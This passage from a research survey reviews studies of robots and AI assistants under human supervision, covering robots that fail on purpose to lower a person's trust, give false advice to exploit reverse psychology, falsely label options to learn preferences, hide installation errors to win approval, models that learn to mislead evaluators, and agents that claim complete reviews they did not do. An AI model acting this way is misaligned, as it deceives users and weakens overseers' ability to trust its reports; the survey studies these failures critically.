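| | Out of sight | 0.540 | 0 |
| Adversary sees all that the friend sees (1 and −0.25) | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Friend sees all that the adversary sees (0.25 and −1) | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

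When the friend's and adversary's views overlap only in part, the robot can help the friend and avoid the adversary altogether. When one view lies inside the other, misleading the adversary also makes the motion less clear to the friend. In the second scene, the decoy path scores lower than the straight path even on the researchers' own objective, a weighted sum of each friend's legibility score and one minus each adversary's. The straight path scores 0.431 + 0.25 × 0.558 = 0.571, and the decoy path scores 0.390 + 0.25 × 0.600 = 0.540. The program may have settled on the worse path because it optimises a modified version of this objective, with settings that Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge need tuning by hand.

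No people watched these paths, so the scores show only what the formula's observer would conclude. The program also takes the weights as given, so a person has to decide beforehand whom the robot should mislead. The trade-off can arise even when the robot isn't trying to mislead the friend. A robot with a weight of 1 for H may move less clearly in front of her because someone else can see what she sees, and to her this could look the same as a robot hiding its goal from her.

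## Showing competence and when people step in

To decide when to take over from a robot, a supervisor has to judge both what it is trying to do and whether it can succeed. The robot's behaviour can change her judgement, and a resulting fall in takeovers may be good or bad. Suppose a robot does 100 jobs and would fail at 20 of them. A nervous supervisor takes over 50 times, catching 10 failures and interrupting 40 jobs that would have gone well. If the robot's behaviour makes her half as likely to take over in every situation, she catches 5 failures and interrupts 20 successes, so she has only become more compliant. If she instead catches 18 failures and interrupts 8 successes, she takes over about as rarely (26 times instead of 25) but is better informed.

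### Acting out a failed attempt

A robot that can't do a task often shows little about why. An arm that grips a cup too heavy for it just stops. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had the arm continue with a motion they call an attempt, which shows what it was trying to do and what prevented it. Their method applies when the gripper gets stuck before it reaches the position the task requires. The planner keeps the gripper there and moves the elbow, shoulder and base the way the gripper would have moved. An arm that can't lift the cup raises its elbow, and a robot that can't push a shelf leans towards it.

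The planner scores the movement of each body part by its length times cosᵏ φ, where φ is the angle between that movement and the one the gripper should have made. Raising k makes direction matter more relative to length. With k = 3, which the researchers used for all five tasks, a movement 30° off counts for about 65% as much as an equally long one in the right direction. Other objectives produced confusing motions. For example, when the planner copied the joint angles of a successful lift, the elbow went down.

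After two pilot studies with 60 people each, Kwon and colleagues made the attempt faster than the return from it and repeated it three times. They then showed 120 people online a simulated robot failing at one task, such as lifting the cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the robot make attempts, and the others saw it back away and return three times to the point where it got stuck, which was the best automatic method until then. Of those who saw attempts, 95% picked the right goal from four options, compared with 60% of the others. They also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among five possible causes, at 2.0 on average compared with 3.0. After seeing both versions, participants rated the robot that made attempts as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it again.

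These people understood the failure better, but Kwon and colleagues did not test whether they could predict what else the robot would fail at, or measure when they would take over. The motion doesn't show whether the cup is too heavy or the arm is too weak, which a person would want to know before handing the robot a kettle. It also can't show that a robot drops things or fails to see them. The planner computes the attempt from where the gripper stopped and where it should have gone, so a robot that could have lifted the cup could make the same motion.

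### The moments that matter

A user can't check what a robot would do in every situation, but in most situations the choice of action hardly matters. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing her only the critical states, where the choice matters a lot. They define a critical state either as one where the robot's policy has low entropy, meaning that it strongly favours a few actions, or as one where the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all actions by more than some threshold.

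Suppose a car can brake, carry on or speed up. On an empty road these actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8, so the best action is only 0.1 better than the average. When the car in front brakes hard, they are worth 10, −20 and −20, and the gap is 20. The entropy definition works only if the robot acts almost at random when nothing is at stake, so the researchers trained their robots with a method that rewards randomness. In practice, they found the value-based definition more reliable.

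The user compares the robot's critical states with her own. When she thinks a situation is critical, she can let the robot act if she has seen it handle a similar one well, but she should take over if nothing similar was among the robot's critical states. For example, a passenger whose car treats pedestrians as critical only at crossings knows to be ready to take over when pedestrians are elsewhere.

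Huang and colleagues first used the video game Pong to test how people respond to different faults. Each of 72 people either saw a set of critical states with at most one fault or was told only that the robot wins 95% of the time. People who saw the robot make a wrong move trusted it much less and took over more often. But people whose set lacked an important state trusted the robot about as much as those who saw a faultless set, and were only slightly more inclined to take over (p = 0.11). A missing example is hard to notice, as is information left out of ambiguous motion. Almost half of the people who saw a faultless set still took over in a critical state that the robot could handle.

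The main study used two neural networks that steered a car past slower traffic. The better one had trained for 10,000 iterations and the weaker one for 3,000, but they crashed almost equally often, once every 700 and once every 640 time steps. The weaker one failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people saw both networks, either in ten critical states each, in ten random states or in a minute of continuous driving. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the weaker network (p = 0.001).

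People who had seen the critical states were also less inclined than the others to take over from either network. Seeing critical states therefore made people both more discriminating and more compliant. The researchers asked people what they would do in still scenes, so the study can't show how many crashes their takeovers would have prevented, and people may be wrong to intervene less with a car that crashes every 640 steps. Huang and colleagues worry that the method is demanding for users, who need to know the task well and must guess from ten examples which other states the robot treats as critical.

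In an assistance game, the states R treats as critical also depend on its belief b. If R carries a chipped old mug as carelessly as a paper cup, H can see that R doesn't know the mug was her grandmother's.

### Correcting a competent robot and an incompetent one

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured what people do when they can physically stop a robot. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm whose task was to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, 64 times in all. They could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact the robot followed a script, and everyone received the maximum payment.

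The experiment had six groups of ten people. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of trials for three of the groups and in 25% for the other three. In half of the failing trials, it was heading for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it would have missed the holes. At each success rate, one group saw predictable motion, one saw legible motion, and one saw illegible motion, in which the arm started out towards places it wasn't going.

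With predictable and legible motion, people corrected a competent robot earlier than an incompetent one. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the competent robot. With legible motion, people stopped the competent robot when 16% of its path remained and the incompetent one when 4% remained. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. The researchers suggest that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Some of the difference may come from mistaken corrections, which were more common with the competent robot and probably tend to come early, before the arm's target is obvious.

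The paper gives these error rates:

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Share of uncorrected motions that were failures | 7.1% | 4.1% |

These figures are inconsistent. The 30 people with the incompetent robot saw 1,440 motions heading for failure and 480 heading for success. If they had missed 11.3% of the failures and needlessly corrected 2.0% of the successes, they would have made about 1,287 corrections, but the paper reports 1,411. Missed failures would also be about a quarter of the motions they left alone, instead of 4.1%. Swapping the two columns in the first and last rows largely removes both problems. These people would then have made 1,409 corrections, and failures would be about 8% of the motions they left alone, close to the 7.1% in the table.

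If the paper swapped these labels, people missed failures four times as often with the competent robot, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. That would be a familiar danger with reliable machines, whose supervisors stop watching closely. For needless corrections, the printed labels fit the counts better. People would then have made both kinds of error with the competent robot, interrupting it when it was right and overlooking some of its rare mistakes.

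Legible motion made no significant difference to how accurately people predicted success or failure. With ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Legible motion may also have been unsuited to these failures, since half of them ended near the right hole, and the start of a swing towards a point beside a hole looks much like the start of a swing towards the hole.

Wang and colleagues also checked the common assumption that people who put more effort into a correction make a more precise one. The correlation was positive in all six groups but never above 0.18. For the incompetent robot, it was 0.18 with predictable motion and 0.01 with legible motion. This was the only significant difference among eleven comparisons, and its p-value of 0.0075 isn't corrected for the other ten. The timing tests also overstate significance because they treat each person's dozens of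 corrections as independent, as the researchers acknowledge.

A robot that learns from corrections usually treats silence as approval. On either reading of the table, the meaning of silence depends on how well the robot has performed so far, so the robot would need to account for that record before updating its belief b.

### Who takes over, and whether it helps

Experience with a robot also changes when people intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to, and everyone saw the same recorded movements until they did. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced users, who waited until closer to when the robot became permanently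 stuck. Novices reacted to obvious signs such as a stalled robot, while people who knew the system gave it time to recover.

The experienced participants' longer waits suggest that they were using a model of the robot's abilities in addition to what they saw on the screen. Waiting longer isn't necessarily better, since the robot never recovered from its final problem in these recordings. The statistical test treats four decisions by one person as if four people had made them, and only five participants were experienced, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

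Even a well-timed takeover may not improve on the robot's action. *Q-OIL* (2026), which presents a method for learning from human interventions, studied eight people familiar with remote control of robots across about 2,000 runs of three simulated tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, as judged by the values a fully trained robot had learned. A robot that treated every correction as right would therefore often learn the wrong thing.

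Supervisors may also have other work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people monitor a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while responding to its alerts and checking the objects it has detected. The robot learns when to request help, so the person doesn't have to notice every problem herself, but she then depends on it to ask when it needs her.

### Planning around a person's trust

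Wang and colleagues advise designers to consider having robots make occasional deliberate mistakes when little is at stake, so that people don't expect too much of them and correct them needlessly. An earlier planner had already produced a similar strategy by itself. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) treated a person's trust as a hidden variable on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot estimates this trust from the person's actions and considers how its own actions will affect it when planning. This makes the planning problem a POMDP, which they call a trust-POMDP.

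The task is to clear a table. The robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object herself. Both receive these rewards:

| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three plastic bottles | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Let p be the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success with an object, which rises with her trust. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she leaves the robot alone with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is p times the reward for success plus (1 − p) times the reward for failure. For the glass, she leaves the robot alone 5% of the time if p is 0.5, half the time if p is 0.75 and 86% of the time if p is 0.9.

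Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to take over and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, with a larger fall if trust had been high. When people took over, trust stayed about the same or dropped slightly, since they never saw whether the robot would have succeeded. The model predicted takeovers slightly better than a model without trust (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), but it had three more parameters, so chance could easily explain the gain.

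A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass because it is worth the most. A wary person then takes over and learns nothing about what the robot can do. The trust-POMDP robot starts with the bottles, where a failure carries no penalty, and leaves the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, this reduced takeovers by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. In an experiment with a real robot arm and 20 people, takeovers fell to zero for the can and by 71% for the glass. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly more in both experiments, although average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots.

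The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every takeover was a mistake. Takeovers would therefore drop whether people had learned something true about the robot or had just grown used to letting it continue. Seeing an arm lift three plastic bottles is weak evidence that it can lift a wine glass, but the model represents trust as one number for the whole robot, so in the model, success with bottles makes people more willing to let it take the glass.

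### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then supposed that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the person should take over. The robot's best plan is to reach for the glass first, while the person is still wary enough to take over. A person who knew how the robot planned could infer from this that it was likely to drop the glass, because a more reliable robot would have started with the bottles. Someone who judged the robot only by its successes and failures would not notice.

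In a further version, the researchers also let the robot fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot now starts with the fish can to find out how much the person trusts it. If she takes over, it goes for the glass next. If she lets it continue, it fails with the bottles on purpose to lower her trust, then reaches for the glass, expecting her to stop it.

The robot loses at most 0.9 in reward by failing with three bottles, and it gains an expected 0.078 for each percentage point this adds to the chance that she takes the glass. The trick is therefore worthwhile if it raises that chance by at least 12 points. With the original bottle reward of 1, it would have had to raise it by 38 points. In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan had an average reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

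She makes the right decision about the glass, but she makes it because she now has a false belief about the bottles. If the two of them clear the table again the next day, she may carry everything herself. The robot uses this roundabout method partly because it can't speak, whereas human teammates, as Chen and colleagues point out, would simply tell each other. They also assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. They didn't test deliberate failure with people, and a person who saw through it might stop treating any of the robot's failures as evidence.

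Later work puts the takeover decision at the centre of such models. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), a robot plans a route on which it encounters incidents. How well it handles them can raise or lower a person's trust, which affects whether she takes over.

### Advice that the robot wants a person to reject

How a robot plans around trust depends on the robot's model of what a distrustful person will do. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares two such models in simulations. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and uses her own judgement, while in the reverse psychology model she does the opposite of what it recommends.

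A robot and a person search 15 sites. The robot scans each one and advises her whether to put on protective gear, which slows her down but prevents injury. Her trust is her good experience divided by her total experience, good and bad. Good advice adds 10 units of good experience, and bad advice adds 20 units of bad experience. She follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust.

At a site with a 90% chance of a threat, the study's costs average about 60 if she goes in with gear and about 100 if she goes in without it. If her trust is one third and she does the opposite whenever she doesn't follow the advice, honestly recommending the gear leads to an average cost of 86. Recommending against it leads to a cost of 73, because two times in three she distrusts the advice and wears the gear. The bad advice usually turns out to be wrong, which lowers her trust and makes false advice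 work even better at the next site. Guo and colleagues found that once trust fell below about one half, the robot gave false advice and kept driving trust down.

Under the disuse model, the robot never gave false advice, because it could only hurt. Anyone who followed it would do the wrong thing, and anyone else would ignore it.

Guo and colleagues also tried a reward that adds a bonus whenever the advice turns out to be right. The table gives average scores over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and a person whose trust starts at one third. Scores closer to zero are better.

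| What the robot assumes and seeks | Person does the opposite | Person uses her own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does the opposite; mission reward only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| She does the opposite; bonus for good advice | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| She uses her own judgement; mission reward only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

Manipulating the person gains the robot 110 points over honest advice if it is right that she does the opposite of what it advises, but loses 98 if it is wrong. When trust started at two thirds, the choice of plan hardly mattered, at least for a person who does the opposite (−798 for the manipulative robot and −801 for the others).

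The manipulated person wears the gear when she should, but she isn't following the robot's advice and is no better informed. She believes less and less of what the robot tells her, although its sensors are accurate. Trust in this model depends only on whether the advice was right, so she never asks why a robot with an accurate scanner keeps giving wrong advice. The study had no human participants, and people may rarely do the exact opposite of what a robot suggests. But the robot can manipulate her without having a hostile goal, because the mission reward counts only her injuries and the team's time.

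The bonus for good advice makes the robot's recommendations worth listening to while the bonus is large. It is 30 points at the first site, so at the dangerous site described above, honest advice would earn about 24 points more in expected bonus than false advice, which outweighs the 13 points the robot would gain by misleading her. The bonus shrinks to 0.04 points by the last site, where the robot again gives false advice to anyone who distrusts it.

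## Why a robot that shares the human's goal may withhold information

The robots in the previous section failed on purpose or gave false advice to work around people who misjudged them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robot can have a reason to withhold information even from a human who makes no mistakes and receives the same payoff as the robot.

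### A game in which each player sees part of the world

In a partially observable assistance game, each player may see only part of the state. This game adds to the basic game a set of possible observations for each player and a rule that gives the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and the two actions just taken. Each player's policy now depends on everything that player has seen and done.

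R can therefore hold private information, such as the contents of a remote machine. It can also change what H sees, because her observations depend partly on its actions. Because these games are so general, no fast algorithm can solve all of them, although the small examples below are easy to solve by hand.

Observation interference is an action by R that leaves H with less information than another action would, when both have the same effect on the world and earn the same immediate reward. If R closes the blinds to keep a room cool and H can no longer see the garden, R has not interfered, because leaving them open would have had a different effect on the world by warming the room.

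Here, one signal carries less information than another if someone who sees the second could produce the first from it without knowing the state of the world, but not the other way round. For example, a light that turns red above 25 degrees carries less information than a thermometer that shows degrees, because anyone who can read the thermometer can work out the colour of the light.

The comparison does not account for what H already knows. If H has already seen her operating system's version number and R stops her from seeing it again, this counts as interference even though she loses no information. Emmons and colleagues accept this flaw because none of their examples depends on it.

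### Passing on what only the robot knows

In the paper's main example, H wants to install CUDA, software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips, and has asked for a list of the versions she can install. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those work with the other software on her machine. Only R knows which ones work. R can't speak to her, but it can remove entries from the list before she sees it. She then picks a version, and both players earn 1 if it is available and works, and 0 otherwise.

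Suppose the full list has four entries and one of them works. If R leaves the list alone, H has to guess and succeeds a quarter of the time. If R removes the three that don't work, she succeeds every time. Removing entries is observation interference, since R could have shown her the full list without penalty. Every optimal policy pair in this game includes this interference.

H does worse with the full list only because R used its own knowledge to choose what the short list contains. This is consistent with the standard result that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, because she can always ignore it. H can benefit from the short list even if she is a naive human, who takes it at face value and doesn't ask why R let her see it.

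But a naive H will also conclude that the missing versions are unavailable, so she may not think to look for one if she later replaces her other software and needs it. The payoff doesn't include that harm because the game ends after this one installation.

R never needs to interfere in this way if it has no private information, meaning H could work out everything R has seen from what she has seen herself. Emmons and colleagues prove this by starting from an optimal pair of policies in which R does interfere and replacing each interfering action with the more informative alternative. H then uses the richer signal to simulate what she would have seen before, and acts on that. She can do this because she knows what R has seen, and therefore when it would have interfered. The new pair earns the same reward, so it is also optimal.

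Interference is also unnecessary if R can send H any message it likes, free of charge. R then reports everything it sees, which leaves it with no private information, and the same argument applies. In the example, it would tell her which version works and leave the list alone. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter in practice. Messages take time to read and H may misunderstand them, so R may still have a reason to interfere when it can send her text. (A free channel also gives a robot the means to persuade her, which matters once its goal may differ from hers.)

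### One action and a whole policy

How much H learns from the shortened list depends on what she knows about R. If she knows only that R has removed some entries, she has lost information. If she knows that R removes exactly the versions that won't work, she can infer from the short list that every version on it is both available and compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. But she can't tell whether a missing version is unavailable or incompatible. Neither list is more informative than the other, because she couldn't produce either one from the other.

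Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference separately for policies. R's policy interferes at some step if R could follow another rule there that has the same effects on the world and the reward but lets H learn more, assuming she knows which rule R follows. Removing the incompatible versions is interference by an action but not by a policy. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which R's policy doesn't interfere. They do this by picking, from the optimal policies, one that leaves H least uncertain about the state of the world.

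An R that satisfies this theorem can still behave strangely. Suppose H's thermometer shows a random number below 0 when it is cold and a random number above 0 when it is warm, and R has better information about the temperature. R could overwrite each reading with a number that encodes what it knows. Each overwrite is interference when H considers it by itself, but if she knows the code, she learns more from the altered readings than from the originals.

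Doing nothing can also count as interference. If R knows that a door is locked, it can show H this by trying to open the door. The attempt changes nothing else in the world, so R withholds information from H if it doesn't try.

### Finding out what the human prefers

R may also interfere to learn H's preferences. Suppose H has to choose one of two computers in a shared cluster for a job. Each is built around either a graphics processor (GPU) or an ordinary processor (CPU), and a CPU may come from Intel or AMD. H cares a lot about whether she gets a GPU or a CPU and a little about the brand, but R knows neither preference. Later, R has to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. In the version Emmons and colleagues work out, H's choice is worth up to 1 point and R's up to 10.

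Suppose both machines on offer have CPUs, one of each brand, and H is equally likely to prefer GPUs or CPUs. If R shows her the truth, she picks her favourite brand and earns 1. R doesn't learn whether she prefers GPUs, so it guesses and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If R instead falsely labels one machine as having a GPU, her choice reveals her preference. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but R's later choice is always right, so the average total is 10.5.

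This works because H is also naive in another way. When her choice can't change the state of the world, she takes the option with the highest immediate reward and never uses the choice as a signal. A pedagogic H could solve the problem without interference by picking the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. This also gives a reward of 10.5, so the game has an optimal pair of policies without interference, as the theorem about private information requires. But the players would have to agree on this code beforehand, and Emmons and colleagues think it implausible that a person would override her own preference about the machines in front of her.

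A channel from R to H doesn't remove this incentive, because H has the information that R lacks. If both can send messages freely, H can tell R that she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is then always an optimal pair of policies in which H is naive and R doesn't interfere, whether by actions or by policy.

The paper's defence of the example is that R may have many decisions to make, and asking H each time would be cumbersome. This seems a weak defence of the false label, because one question would settle the preference for all later decisions, just as the label does, without losing H half a point or leaving her expecting a GPU that isn't there.

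### Fewer mistakes with less detail

R may have a reason to withhold information from H if she makes mistakes, even when neither player has private information. Suppose H has to run a command with one of two flags. The better flag is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. R can give her the manual, from which she learns which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary, from which she learns only which is better. H is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

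With the manual, she has a 50% chance of learning that the better flag is worth 7, in which case she picks it 99.9% of the time. Otherwise she learns that it is worth 1 and picks it only 73% of the time. Her average payoff is 3.86. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4, picks it 98% of the time, and averages 3.93. R therefore does better by giving her the summary, which is interference both as an action and as a policy.

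H makes more mistakes with the manual than with the summary because she learns from it that little is at stake, and a Boltzmann-rational person is careless when the stakes are small. Emmons and colleagues instead say that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't represent length. A real person may have a good reason to be careless about small stakes, such as saving her attention for decisions that matter. In that case, the summary only makes her take more care over a trivial choice than she would want to.

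Which document is better also depends on β. In this example, the manual is better if β is below about 0.8, because someone who makes many mistakes gains a lot from knowing when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues proved that, for a single decision, extra information never hurts when β is small enough. When β is large, withholding detail helps as long as the detail never changes which option is best, but the advantage shrinks towards zero as H's choices approach perfection. R would have to know β quite well to be sure that withholding helps, and at β = 1 the gain is only 0.07 on a payoff of almost 4.

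### Choosing among five products

When both players have private information, R has to weigh what H can learn from its interference against what she loses by it. Emmons and colleagues simulated this with five products, each worth the sum of two attributes, h and r, drawn at random between 0 and 1. H sees only h. R sees r for some or all of the products, and can black out products so that H won't pick them. H then picks one of the rest by the Boltzmann model, using h alone. For a given number of blackouts, R does best to black out the products with the lowest r, counting any r it can't see as 0.5.

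Simple arithmetic gives the average payoff in three extreme cases:

| Products blacked out | R sees no r, H makes no mistakes | R sees every r, H makes no mistakes | R sees every r, H picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If the robot has no private information, blacking out products only does harm. If the robot and the human both know something useful, it is best to black out two or three products. If the human chooses at random, the robot should leave her a single product, which amounts to choosing for her.

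The simulations, with 30,000 games for each setting, covered the cases between these extremes. When R saw r for two products and H chose almost at random (β = 0.01), four blackouts were best, even though R knew less about the products than H did. As β rose, heavy interference did more harm because it destroyed what H knew. R had more reason to interfere when it had more private observations.

If R could tell a faultless H all five values of r, she would pick the product with the highest total and average 1.48. Even the best blackouts are a poor substitute for telling her these values. The simulation also covers only one game and one kind of human error, and no people took part.

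### What the human must know to avoid false beliefs

A person's beliefs are calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance turn out to be true 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues proved that H can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world, even while R interferes, if she knows the rules of the game and R's policy. She treats R as part of her surroundings and works out what it would have done in each possible state. If R changes its policy from round to round, she also needs to know its starting policy and its update rule. She doesn't have to be certain of R's policy if she has calibrated probabilities over the possible policies.

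In the cluster example, suppose half of all pairs include a GPU machine, and R falsely labels one machine as having a GPU in each of the other pairs. An H who knows this gives a GPU label a 50% chance of being true, so she is less certain than she would be with honest labels, but not mistaken. If she wants a GPU, her best choice is still the labelled machine, so R learns her preference anyway. A naive H would be sure of the label and wrong half the time.

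This is why Emmons and colleagues speak of "interference" rather than "deception". R's action adds to H's uncertainty, but an H who knows R's policy doesn't end up with a false belief. The choice of word depends heavily on H knowing the policy. Dragan and colleagues include hiding information in their definition of deceptive motion, so they would call much of this deception whatever H knows. The naive human, whose behaviour makes the examples plausible, doesn't consider R's policy. She and the calibrated H may press the same keys and earn the same payoff, so an observer can't tell from the payoff which of them R is dealing with.

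Most people who use an assistant don't know its policy. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could tell users when an assistant has filtered what they see and let them override the filter. With such a notice, the short list of CUDA versions wouldn't mislead the user.

### Training a robot on approval

An optimal R in these games chooses its actions for their outcome. Developers can't give a system θ directly, so they often train it on people's judgements of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare records of what a system did, and the system learns to maximise a reward function fitted to their choices. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when people see only part of what the system did but the method assumes they saw everything. People then judge each record by what they think probably happened,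 so training favours the behaviour that looks best to them, which may not have the best outcome.

In their example, an assistant installs Nvidia drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, which is worth another 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. H reads only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, but hiding a failure reduces the reward by a further r because she dislikes having errors hidden from her. If the log shows only the driver installation, either the assistant stopped there, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The table assumes that r is 1 and that she gives each explanation a 50% chance.

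| What happened after the drivers | True value | Value H infers from the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installation worked | 11 | 11 |
| It failed and the error is in the log | −4 | −4 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stopped | 1 | −2 |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one but looks better. If the installation works half the time, an assistant that hides its errors earns 3 on average but appears to earn 4.5, while one that shows them earns 3.5, as it appears to. Training therefore produces the assistant that hides errors.

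Hiding stops being worthwhile only when H assigns a probability above 5/(5 + r) to a hidden failure. With r = 1, that threshold is about 83%. If H hated hidden errors enough to make r = 20, the threshold would fall to 20%.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, and H is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but H estimates its value at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and H estimates this correctly, so training favours the attempt. The assistant then runs an installation that is very likely to fail, because doing so shows H that it isn't hiding a failure.

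Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as a system earning better ratings by making people overestimate it more. They define overjustification as a system giving up real value, with people underestimating it less as a result. They prove that when a person's observations are fully determined by what happened, training that selects a worse policy over the truly best ones must produce at least one of these failures.

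Both problems disappear if H reasons perfectly and knows the exact policy of the system she is rating. Much the same knowledge kept her beliefs calibrated in the assistance game. She would know that this assistant hides its errors, so she would interpret a short log as a failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

They also tried building H's limited view into the training method. With a simulated human, this produced the best policy in three of the four cases where the ordinary method had failed. In the fourth, which used the numbers in the table, the assistant still hid its errors. H can't tell a successful installation with error messages switched off from an ordinary success, so her ratings don't show how much she values each, and the method may overestimate the value of the first.

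Emmons and colleagues offer a companion example in which R and H receive the same reward. R has to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and can switch logging on first. The installation works half the time. H then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Not running it is worth 0. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so H doesn't run it and both get 0. With a log, she runs it only when CUDA works, and both get 0.5 on average. The optimal R therefore switches logging on, which reveals any failed installation to H.

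The assistant that Lang and colleagues describe is rewarded by H's opinion of the outcome, whereas this R is rewarded by the outcome itself. H also still has a decision to make here, and what she learns from the log improves it. The same would be true if she were deciding whether to switch R off. If she had nothing left to decide, an R that shared her payoff would gain nothing by showing her the errors, unless she valued knowing about them for its own sake.

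### People who approved wrong answers

In 2024, the danger that approval training teaches systems to mislead was mostly theoretical. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested it with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People checked the models' work from before and after RLHF without being told which version they were judging. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and the model supplied an argument for its answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

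The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one from people's ratings of similar answers and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
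|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' answers were correct barely more often than before, but the models had become better at defending wrong ones, for example by inventing statistics or picking out passages that seemed to support them. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and more often passed all the evaluators' tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

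When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on true correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem, as Lang and colleagues' model predicts. The evidence on programs is weaker, because that experiment had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, and its reward was a stand-in for human judgement. Wen and colleagues also found that a method that had caught almost every flawed program from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on programs from their own model.

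### Agents that misreport their own work

Current models do longer jobs, and the person who assigned the job often reads only the final report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared these reports with records of what the agents had done. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. They credited an agent with reading a file if even one line found only in that file appeared in what it had read. Each set of files was small enough for every model to take in at once, and the researchers had planted defects in the files.

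| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left a gap and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left a gap and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the runs that left a gap, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. The share ranged from 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone had to look again.

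Even if every agent that touched all the files had claimed to have read everything, the claim would have been true in only 366 of 775 cases (47%). A calibrated reader should take this rate into account, whereas a naive reader would have believed the claim every time.

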